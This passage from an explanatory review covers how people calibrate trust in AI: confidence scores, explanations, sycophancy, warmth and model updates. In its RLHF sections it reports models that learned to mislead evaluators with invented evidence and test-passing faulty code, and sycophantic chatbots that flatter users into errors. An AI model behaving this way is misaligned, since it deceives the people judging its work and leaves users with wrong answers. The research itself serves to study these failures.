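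Deliberate miscalibration can sometimes help. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that appeared more confident than it was improved people's accuracy, because people do not interpret probabilities perfectly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports that overly cautious probabilities from an AI taught novices to make less extreme judgements about blood cells, while another 100 people saw well-calibrated probabilities from the same AI. Both distortions offset a particular error in people's judgement, and could make matters worse for users with the opposite error.

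### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

People can learn to allow for an AI's overconfidence if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials each. In every trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's choice of the colour with the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so participants could improve only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

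The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. With standard confidence, the best policy was to accept answers with confidence above 50%. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed condition, low-confidence answers were more likely to be right.

The researchers describe each participant's interpretation of the AI's confidence with the formula

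log[*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)]

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The logarithm converts a probability to log-odds, which are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers the participant's estimate for every answer. Sensitivity, *w*, is how strongly the participant responds to differences in stated confidence. If *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, the participant's estimate equals the AI's stated confidence. If *w* = 0, the participant ignores stated confidence, and if *w* is negative, the participant treats higher confidence as a sign that the AI is less likely to be right.

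Participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. They therefore treated a stated 50% as about 65%, a stated 90% as 89% and a stated 10% as 29%. After each trial, the model updates both numbers:

prediction error = *g* − *v*

new *b* = *b* + α<sub>b</sub> × prediction error

new *w* = *w* + α<sub>w</sub> × prediction error × log[*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)]

where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rates α<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>w</sub> set the size of each step, and they can differ after right and wrong answers.

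Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% confidence and is wrong. The participant gave it a 0.89 chance of being right, so the prediction error is −0.89. After wrong answers in this condition, the average learning rates were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. Baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.41, to 0.19, and sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.10, to 0.59. The participant will treat the next "90%" as about 82%.

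| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials | *b*, first to last trial | *w*, first to last trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 0.61 to 0.27 | about 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 0.62 to −1.9 | about 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 0.57 to 2.5 | about 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.59 to −1.2 |

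By the end, people with the overconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. Judging by their final values, they treated a stated 60% as about 32%, while people with the underconfident AI treated a stated 40% as about 80%. Participants with the overconfident AI had learned which answers to doubt. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers fell from 62% to 19%, and they still accepted 92% of right answers in the last ten trials.

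Participants found reversed confidence much harder. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In the reversed condition 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the others. The learners ended with an average *w* of −2.15, so they had started to treat high confidence as a sign that the AI was wrong. The non-learners ended with an average of 0.01, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right but had not realised that it suggested an error.

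The 44% is approximate because 20 trials are a short test. A participant with a 70% chance of judging each trial correctly would be classed as a non-learner about 23% of the time, and one who was guessing would be classed as a learner about 13% of the time.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, whose participants did no better after a warning and feedback but had only ten trials with feedback. After ten trials with the overconfident AI, Li and Steyvers's participants had averaged just 55%. The dots task also made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew the pattern could judge 97% of answers correctly from the confidence score alone, which corresponds to an AUC close to 1. The GPT-4.1 scores in the puzzle task had an AUC of only 0.62, so users would need far more feedback to learn from them.

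Li and Steyvers call *b* "baseline trust", but they inferred *b* and *w* from participants' judgements of whether the AI was right, not from a trust questionnaire. Both numbers therefore measure expectations of accuracy rather than trust as an attitude. Participants made no decisions of their own, so the experiment has no measure of team accuracy.

### When the user has other information

A well-calibrated AI can still mislead a sensible user, because calibration doesn't depend on what the user already believes. Suppose an assistant tells a bookkeeper the chance that a cost is an asset rather than a running expense. On 200 borderline questions, an outdated rule misleads the bookkeeper. The table shows how many of the costs are actually assets.

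| Assistant's stated chance of an asset | Bookkeeper thinks it is not an asset | Bookkeeper thinks it is an asset | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| 60% | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 of 100 |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated, as the last column shows. The best policy would be for the bookkeeper to answer the opposite of what they think, which would get 140 of the 200 right. But no reasonable person would do that without knowing about the outdated rule. A bookkeeper who becomes more willing to answer "asset" as the assistant's confidence or their own rises can get at most 120 right, by always following the assistant.

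*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that this can happen with any user who places more trust in more confident predictions. The solution it proposes is human-alignment, which requires that the true chance of an outcome never falls when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

alignment error = largest value of P(*a*, *h*) − P(*a*′, *h*′), where *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′

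P(*a*, *h*) is the true chance of the outcome when the AI's confidence in it is *a* and the person's is *h*. In the example, the error is 0.4 because the true chance falls from 60% to 20% along the first row as the bookkeeper's confidence rises.

A developer can reduce the error by multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. The assistant would ask for the bookkeeper's view first. Depending on the answer, it would then state 60% or 20% where it now states 40%, and 80% or 40% where it now states 60%. A bookkeeper who followed it would get all 140 right.

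Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. They gained a point for each correct guess and lost a point for each wrong one, and each point was worth £0.12.

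The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the poorly aligned group, if the pile had more red cards than the AI's confidence suggested, participants saw a sample with too many black cards, and vice versa. A second group saw samples biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw fair samples. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the first group, 0.10 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

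Alignment mattered most when a participant's first guess was not the best one. In these rounds, the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the poorly aligned group. This was partly because people and the AI disagreed more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave the AI more opportunities to correct a bad guess.

However, these groups saw different cards, so they differed in people's own information as well as in how well the AI's confidence aligned with it. A fourth group is a cleaner test of what a developer could do. Its cards were selected in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration, using data from 302 other participants. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The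 evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess was already the best one and weak when it was not. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from a finer adjustment or more data.

Alignment may also help people learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can more efficiently find the best way to combine the two confidences when they are perfectly aligned. In data from two human-participant studies, where alignment was imperfect, a simulated learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that did not.

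### Explanations and probabilities

A confidence score can suggest that an answer is doubtful but doesn't show why. An explanation gives the user something to check, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on visual puzzles and on logic questions from a law-school admission test (LSAT). Each participant answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. Some saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model, and others saw it with a probability for every option. Each group had 20 people.

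| | Puzzles, explanation | Puzzles, probabilities | LSAT, explanation | LSAT, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| AI errors corrected | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.54 | 4.45 | 4.00 |

On the puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors. But each percentage comes from only 80 answers, and the differences between the four AI-assisted groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). These groups also included people who saw only the answer and people who saw a heat map. Overall accuracy was also similar across the four groups, at 53.5% to 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people without AI.

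The comparison is also between different AIs. The explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities with answers from a specialised puzzle-solving model, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. An error counted as corrected only if participants then chose the right answer from eight options, so someone could rightly reject the AI's answer and still fail to correct it.

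On the LSAT questions, a single AI supplied both the explanations and the probabilities, and explanations were clearly better. People who saw explanations averaged 72.5% correct and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Those who saw probabilities averaged 47.0%, and those who saw only the AI's answer averaged 48.5%. One likely reason is that the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on these questions, whereas the specialised model's probabilities on the puzzles were more spread out. Another is that people can check a verbal argument more easily against a verbal question than against a picture. Cohen and colleagues point out that the two experiments differed in too many ways to separate these causes.

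Trust ratings were highest for whichever format had the highest accuracy, but neither set of differences in trust was statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation. Their confidence in their own answers hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation.

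Whether an explanation helps may depend on its content. In the trivia tournament of *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

People may also fail to use the information in a set of probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the puzzle participants who saw the AI's probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It would have got 69.5% right, while the participants themselves got 60.5% right. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and tested it on the same answers, so it might do less well with new participants.

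## When the AI is tuned to be more agreeable or warm

An assistant can become more agreeable without its developer planning it, because developers train assistants partly on people's ratings and people often rate agreement highly. Agreeableness and warmth tend to occur together, but agreeableness changes an assistant's answers to suit the user's view, while warmth changes its manner, for instance by adding friendly phrases, praise or emojis.

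### How ratings can reward agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's ratings of a model's answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The developer then trains the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If the raters approve of wrong answers that sound convincing or flattering, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the training reinforces them.

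Suppose bookkeepers state their own view with each question and rate the reply before anyone has checked it. They approve 90% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of those that don't. As before, they answer 70 of 100 two-option questions correctly when working alone. An independent assistant is right on 80 and agrees with them on 62. The last row shows the result if they instead rated the answers after an accountant had checked them, and approved 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

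| | Independent assistant | Assistant that always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of 100) | 80 | 70 |
| Approval, rated immediately | 79% | 90% |
| Approval, rated after checking | 74% | 66% |

Training on immediate ratings would favour the assistant that always agrees, even though it is less accurate and can't correct any of the bookkeepers' mistakes. Such training would also make the assistant's agreement useless as evidence of accuracy.

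OpenAI described a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for many users. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) cites OpenAI's admission that optimising for short-term satisfaction had produced "overly supportive but disingenuous responses". This is a developer's diagnosis after the event, so it can't establish how much of the change came from the ratings.

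An earlier experiment tested whether people judge a model's answers more accurately after such training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

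| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, but the models were hardly more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become lazier. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers, and write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy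 improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

This experiment tested persuasion more than agreement, because the evaluators gave no opinions for the models to agree with. It used models with about seven billion parameters, which are far weaker than current assistants. Evaluators rated their confidence in each answer, but the payment scheme discouraged them from answering "50%", so the ratings measure calibration poorly.

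### Accuracy under pressure and users' trust

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to put accuracy first, point out flawed reasoning and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic version affirmed the user before gently raising any concern, and they told the hard-sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong. The default version had no added instructions.

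The researchers then tested the versions on questions about common falsehoods, with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. They also gave each version both sides of the same personal conflict and counted how often it told both parties they were not at fault.

| | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
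| Told both sides they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The versions had scored about equally on general knowledge when nobody challenged them, so the gaps in accuracy reflect how readily they gave in to the user. Differences were smaller in a test where the user only questioned an answer, with wrong changes of answer ranging from 4.2% for the objective version to 15.4% for the hard-sycophantic one. The 8.7% figure therefore applies to a determined user arguing with a model instructed to give in.

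Two hundred people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted its information and reasoning. Trust averaged 3.73 for the objective version and 4.26 for the default. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). Participants also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. The sycophantic versions did not score detectably higher than the default on any of these measures, perhaps because the default was already quite agreeable.

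About 37% of discussions changed the participant's opinion rating, with no detectable difference between versions. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default. Losing confidence isn't necessarily harmful on a contested question, because an assistant that raises good objections should make some people less sure.

Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. Those with the objective version added the most text, about 15 words on average, against 7 to 9 for the others. Quality improved by 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the objective version, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic version, 0.29 with the default and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic version. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the researchers found no detectable difference in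 final quality. A language model graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy for better feedback to make much difference.

The main limitation is that Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust in different tasks. The policy questions had no right answers, so participants had little chance to learn that the objective version was more reliable under pressure. As the researchers point out, their lower trust in it is therefore not evidence that they preferred wrong answers.

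Tone could also explain the lower trust, because the objective version left out praise, criticised people's reasoning without being asked and acknowledged uncertainty. People still rated it on the positive side of the scale's midpoint.

### Equal ratings for a much worse assistant

Bo and colleagues measured people's performance and their opinions of the AI in the same task. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, each containing four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. The researchers told one chatbot to be sycophantic and gave the other no such instruction, so it usually corrected the misconceptions.

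The researchers scored each repair from 0% (no better than the original program) to 100% (as good as a fully corrected one). Students' repairs averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not clearly above 0%. Students over-relied on unhelpful advice in 3% of their interactions with the corrective chatbot and 47.4% of those with the sycophantic one.

Yet students gave both chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The students could see how well their programs performed, but they worked on a different program with each chatbot, so they could easily blame a poor result on a harder task.

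The sycophantic and corrective chatbots did about equally well on multiple-choice computer science questions, and their answers to open-ended questions about the programs were similarly accurate. The sycophantic chatbot did worse when a student's question contained a mistake. On 80 such questions, a language-model judge rated the corrective chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one more accurate 23% of the time.

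Students wrote down their theories about the errors before using the chatbot and were encouraged to start from them. In pilot tests, people who just asked what was wrong with the code revealed little of what they believed, and the chatbots behaved alike. The harm therefore applies mainly to people who bring a mistaken theory to the AI. The corrective chatbot had an advantage over an ordinary assistant because the researchers had used the correct solutions to identify each student's misconceptions.

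The study had only 24 students, so similar ratings do not rule out a modest difference in trust. One rating item, "I can rely on the chatbot", is close to a trust question, but the researchers did not use a full trust scale.

### Agreement, praise and perceived sincerity

People sometimes trust an agreeable AI more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which later appeared in *Science*. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's verdict on their behaviour. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Some used a version that approved of their behaviour, while others used one that criticised it.

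Participants rated the AI on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. In the live conversations, the approving version scored 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust. In the imagined conflicts, it scored 6% higher on both. Participants in both experiments were also 13% more willing to use the approving AI again.

Neither experiment could measure accuracy in the usual sense, but the imagined conflicts offer a rough substitute because they came from an online forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants who read an approving verdict rated their own behaviour about two points closer to "right" on a seven-point scale than those who read a critical one. Participants therefore trusted the AI more when it led them away from the forum's judgement, although a forum vote is a weak standard of right and wrong.

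In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, so some of the difference in trust may have come from people's dislike of a chatbot that condemned them whatever they had done.

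Sun and Wang varied agreement and praise independently. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all of which began with a balanced overview. Two of the chatbots then shifted to the participant's view, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot was complimentary and the other was neutral in tone. The table shows how authentic participants found each chatbot on a seven-point scale.

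| | Kept a balanced view | Shifted to the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Shifting to agree with participants made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was complimentary and more authentic when it was neutral. Many participants distrusted the combination of praise and agreement, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". One participant with a neutral chatbot took its shift as a sign that they had made good points.

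Sun and Wang conclude that shifting lowers trust in a complimentary AI and raises trust in a neutral one. Their evidence is indirect, because the interaction they report is for authenticity. They also estimated how much of this interaction carried over to trust. The effect of shifting on cognitive trust (trust in competence and reliability) through authenticity was 0.16 points lower with compliments than without them (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.37).

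Shifting also made participants less annoyed and less inclined to look for flaws, which raised cognitive trust by an estimated 0.25 points. This gain appears larger than the loss, so participants may not have trusted the complimentary chatbot less overall when it shifted, though the two estimates come from separate models and can't simply be added. The compliments were also a weak test of flattery, since participants rated the demeanour of the complimentary chatbots only slightly higher than that of the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81 out of 7).

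In the experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the AI's verdict sounded as if it came from a close friend or a machine. If they coded their variables in the usual way, their estimates imply that approval raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the AI sounded like a machine and hardly at all when it sounded like a friend. Both experiments suggest that people find agreement more sincere from an AI that doesn't sound friendly.

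### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible because the experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved of people's behaviour with one that condemned it, so a large effect on trust is unsurprising. Naveed and Fain found a similar preference for the default model over a blunter one, but no preference between the default model and more sycophantic ones. Trust seems to fall when an AI criticises people more than they expect, but to rise little when an already agreeable AI becomes more so.

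The way an AI words its corrections probably matters too. The corrective chatbot in the programming experiment used the model's ordinary friendly manner, and students did not rate it lower for disagreeing with them. The objective version in the policy discussions had instructions to be direct and skip unnecessary praise. A developer might therefore be able to build an AI that corrects users' mistakes and keeps their trust. However, people accept a correction to a program more easily than criticism of how they treated a friend, so politeness may help less with personal matters.

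Trust also depends on whether the agreement looks sincere. Most of the programming students did not notice the sycophancy, so it gave them no reason to trust the chatbot less. In the discussions of self-driving cars, participants had seen the chatbot present both sides before it changed its position, and lavish praise made the change look like an attempt to please. Sycophancy may be most dangerous when it is subtle, because users who notice flattery can at least be wary of it.

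Trust does not necessarily follow accuracy. If the bookkeepers' assistant began to agree with their mistakes about new tax rules, the number of wrong entries would go up, but their trust in it might rise, fall or stay the same depending on its manner.

### Warmth and accuracy

A model can be warm without agreeing with the user, but training for warmth can also make it more agreeable. The warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues made more factual errors than the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that the same research found an 11-point rise in sycophancy. The instructions for rewriting the training conversations may explain why. They required every factual detail to stay the same, but also called for replies that reassured users and validated their feelings. A model trained on such replies may learn to validate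 users' beliefs as well.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested how a chatbot's warmth affects users. The 199 participants answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and the chatbot gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm version reworded the neutral version's answers, opening with "Amazing question!" and adding emojis. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

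The table shows how warmth changed the odds of each outcome. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely with the warm chatbot.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Answered correctly overall | 1.2 | 0.23 |

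Yazan and colleagues emphasise the statistically significant increase in agreement with wrong answers, but agreement with right answers rose almost as much, and that increase only just missed significance. In signal detection terms, warmth therefore seems to have mainly changed people's bias, making them more willing to follow the chatbot in general. There is little sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

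This may also be why accuracy hardly changed. The chatbot was right half the time, so following it more often brought gains as well as losses. When it was wrong, people who rejected its answer still had three other options and often chose another wrong one.

The estimates are uncertain because the analysis adjusted for ratings that participants gave after each answer, including their confidence and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. If warmth influenced those ratings, adjusting for them may have removed part of its effect or distorted it.

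Participants over-relied on the chatbot even though they could check its answers. 82 participants visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 visited no such websites at all. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit these websites and more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

However, Yazan and colleagues asked participants only after the task how much they trusted chatbots for information search in general. They then used the answers to predict behaviour, treating trust as a stable trait. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants trusted the warm chatbot more than the neutral one.

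### Warmth and trust

In the flood-barrier experiment, *Personalized to Persuade*, the same researchers did ask participants how much they trusted the assistant they had just used. Neither warmth nor contextualised answers detectably changed trust. Competent trust, meaning trust in the assistant's ability, averaged 5.09 out of 7 for the plain, neutral assistant and between 4.79 and 4.87 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

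Participants rated their trust after the conversation and their final decision on the budget, so these scores are outcomes, not baselines. The comparison between the assistants is still fair because the researchers assigned them at random, but the link between trust and behaviour is hard to interpret. People with more competent trust were more likely to reject the experts' budget, as the assistant had argued they should. Trust may have led them to follow the assistant, or they may have reported more trust because they had just followed it.

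Between 54% and 60% of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between assistants. Yazan and colleagues designed the budget question to have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people were wrong to change their minds.

Competence appears to affect trust much more than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used instructions to set a chatbot's warmth and competence each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. The 58 participants talked with all nine versions, on topics from biology to relationship advice, and rated their trust in each on a seven-point scale.

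| Change in the chatbot | Effect of competence on trust | Effect of warmth on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal to medium | +1.97 | +0.54 |
| Medium to maximal | +0.34 | +0.06 |
| Minimal to maximal | +2.31 | +0.60 |

Over the full range, competence had nearly four times the effect of warmth. Much of competence's effect came from the low rating of the minimally competent chatbot, which a developer is unlikely to release. A realistic update might make a cold assistant moderately warm while reducing its competence from maximal to medium. If the two effects are additive, as the absence of a detectable interaction suggests, trust would rise by about 0.2 points (0.54 − 0.34) despite the drop in competence.

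The same update would lower trust in an assistant that was already moderately warm, because extra warmth would add only 0.06 points. This may apply to most current assistants, since participants in both warmth experiments by Yazan and colleagues rated even the neutral version fairly warm.

Kadambi and colleagues set the chatbot's competence through instructions and did not score its answers or participants' decisions. The results show that people trust an AI more when it seems competent, but they don't show whether people could detect a small loss of accuracy in a friendly AI.

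### Which studies measured both sides

Few of these studies recorded both how well people performed and how much they trusted the AI they were using.

| Study | People's accuracy or performance | Attitude to the AI | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Improvement in a program | Ratings of helpfulness and reliability | Nearly, but no trust scale |
| Wen and colleagues | Judgements of the AI's answers | Confidence in each answer | Partly |
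| *The Decision to Verify* | Quiz answers | Trust in chatbots in general | Partly |
| Naveed and Fain | Email quality | One trust item, from a different task | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | Performance and moral trust | No, trust only |
| Sun and Wang | None | Cognitive and affective trust | No, trust only |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | None, as there was no right answer | Emotional and competent trust | No, trust and behaviour only |
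| Kadambi and colleagues | None | Trust rating for each version | No, trust only |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | None, only the AI's accuracy | None | No, AI accuracy only |

Two of the experiments could have become combined designs with a small addition. The programming students could have completed a trust scale for each chatbot, and the quiz participants could have rated their trust in the chatbot they used. Varying accuracy and tone separately, as in the earlier two-by-two example, would then show whether a friendlier tone makes people slower to notice that an assistant has become less accurate.

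## When the AI changes during use

People who use an AI for long enough learn where it tends to go wrong, and they check its work there. An update can make this knowledge outdated. The person and the AI may then do worse together, even with fewer AI mistakes in total, if some of those mistakes fall where the person has stopped checking.

### Why a better model can make a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor acts on some of those errors.

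The bookkeeper could have the same problem. Suppose they ask an assistant 60 questions about depreciation and 40 about new tax rules. The old version gets all the depreciation questions right but only half of the tax questions. The bookkeeper knows this, so they accept the depreciation answers unchecked, but check every tax answer and correct the mistakes. The table shows three possible updates, each raising the assistant's overall accuracy from 80% to 85%.

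| | Old version | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation answers right (of 60, unchecked) | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Tax answers right (of 40, all checked) | 20 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Old version's right answers that stay right (of 80) | – | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong entries in the books | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

After update A, the bookkeeper keeps accepting the depreciation answers, and ten wrong entries reach the books. The bookkeeper had stopped looking for errors in those answers because their trust closely matched the old version.

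Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Update B scores 80/80 = 100%, while updates A and C both score 70/80 = 88%. Update C does no harm because its new errors are all in answers that the bookkeeper checks. Bansal and colleagues call such an update locally compatible, meaning that the new version is right in every case where this user trusted the old version and the old version was right. A developer with thousands of users rarely knows which answers each of them has stopped checking, so the score counts every new error.

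They tested the idea with a game in which online workers labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The true labels were random, so players could not learn the task itself, but they could learn when Marvin tended to be wrong, for example on blue squares. A player who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A player could instead have the right answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answers also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

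Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. Players did better after the compatible update, but those who got the incompatible one did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, even though they could have earned 1 cent per object by accepting every answer from the new Marvin.

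Performance settled again as players learned the new pattern. Players saw the result of every decision at once, but a bookkeeper without such quick feedback might take months to relearn. Some updates do not last that long; OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days. But a real assistant's errors rarely follow a rule as neat as "blue squares", so its users may have less exact knowledge to lose. The game measured team performance but did not include a trust questionnaire.

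Ordinary training does nothing to prevent incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved predictions, but compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. To raise them, the researchers changed what the training minimises:

total loss = *L* + λ × *D*

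*L* is the usual penalty for wrong or hesitant predictions. *D*, called dissonance, is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right. Setting λ, the weight on *D*, to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 makes an error on one of those cases count twice as much as the same error elsewhere. At first, raising λ made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. Training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs worked less well, partly because the old model's confidence was poorly calibrated.

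### How past experience slows trust

Users who get feedback can eventually adjust to an update, but a long good record may delay them. Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang proposed a simple model of this process for people who work with robots:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds to α, each failure adds to β, and trust is α/(α + β). Suppose both start at 1 and each result adds 1. After 90 successes and 10 failures, trust is 91/102 = 0.89. If an update then cuts the AI's accuracy to 50%, trust after 20 more answers, 10 of them correct, is 101/122 = 0.83. Trust would take about 100 answers after the update to fall to 0.70, and about 300 to fall to 0.60.

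The table shows how the result depends on the length of the record and on how the user weighs it. In the last row, each past result loses 5% of its weight with every new answer.

| Record before the update | How results count | Trust before | Trust after 20 answers at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 right | Equally | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 90 of 100 right | Equally | 0.89 | 0.83 |
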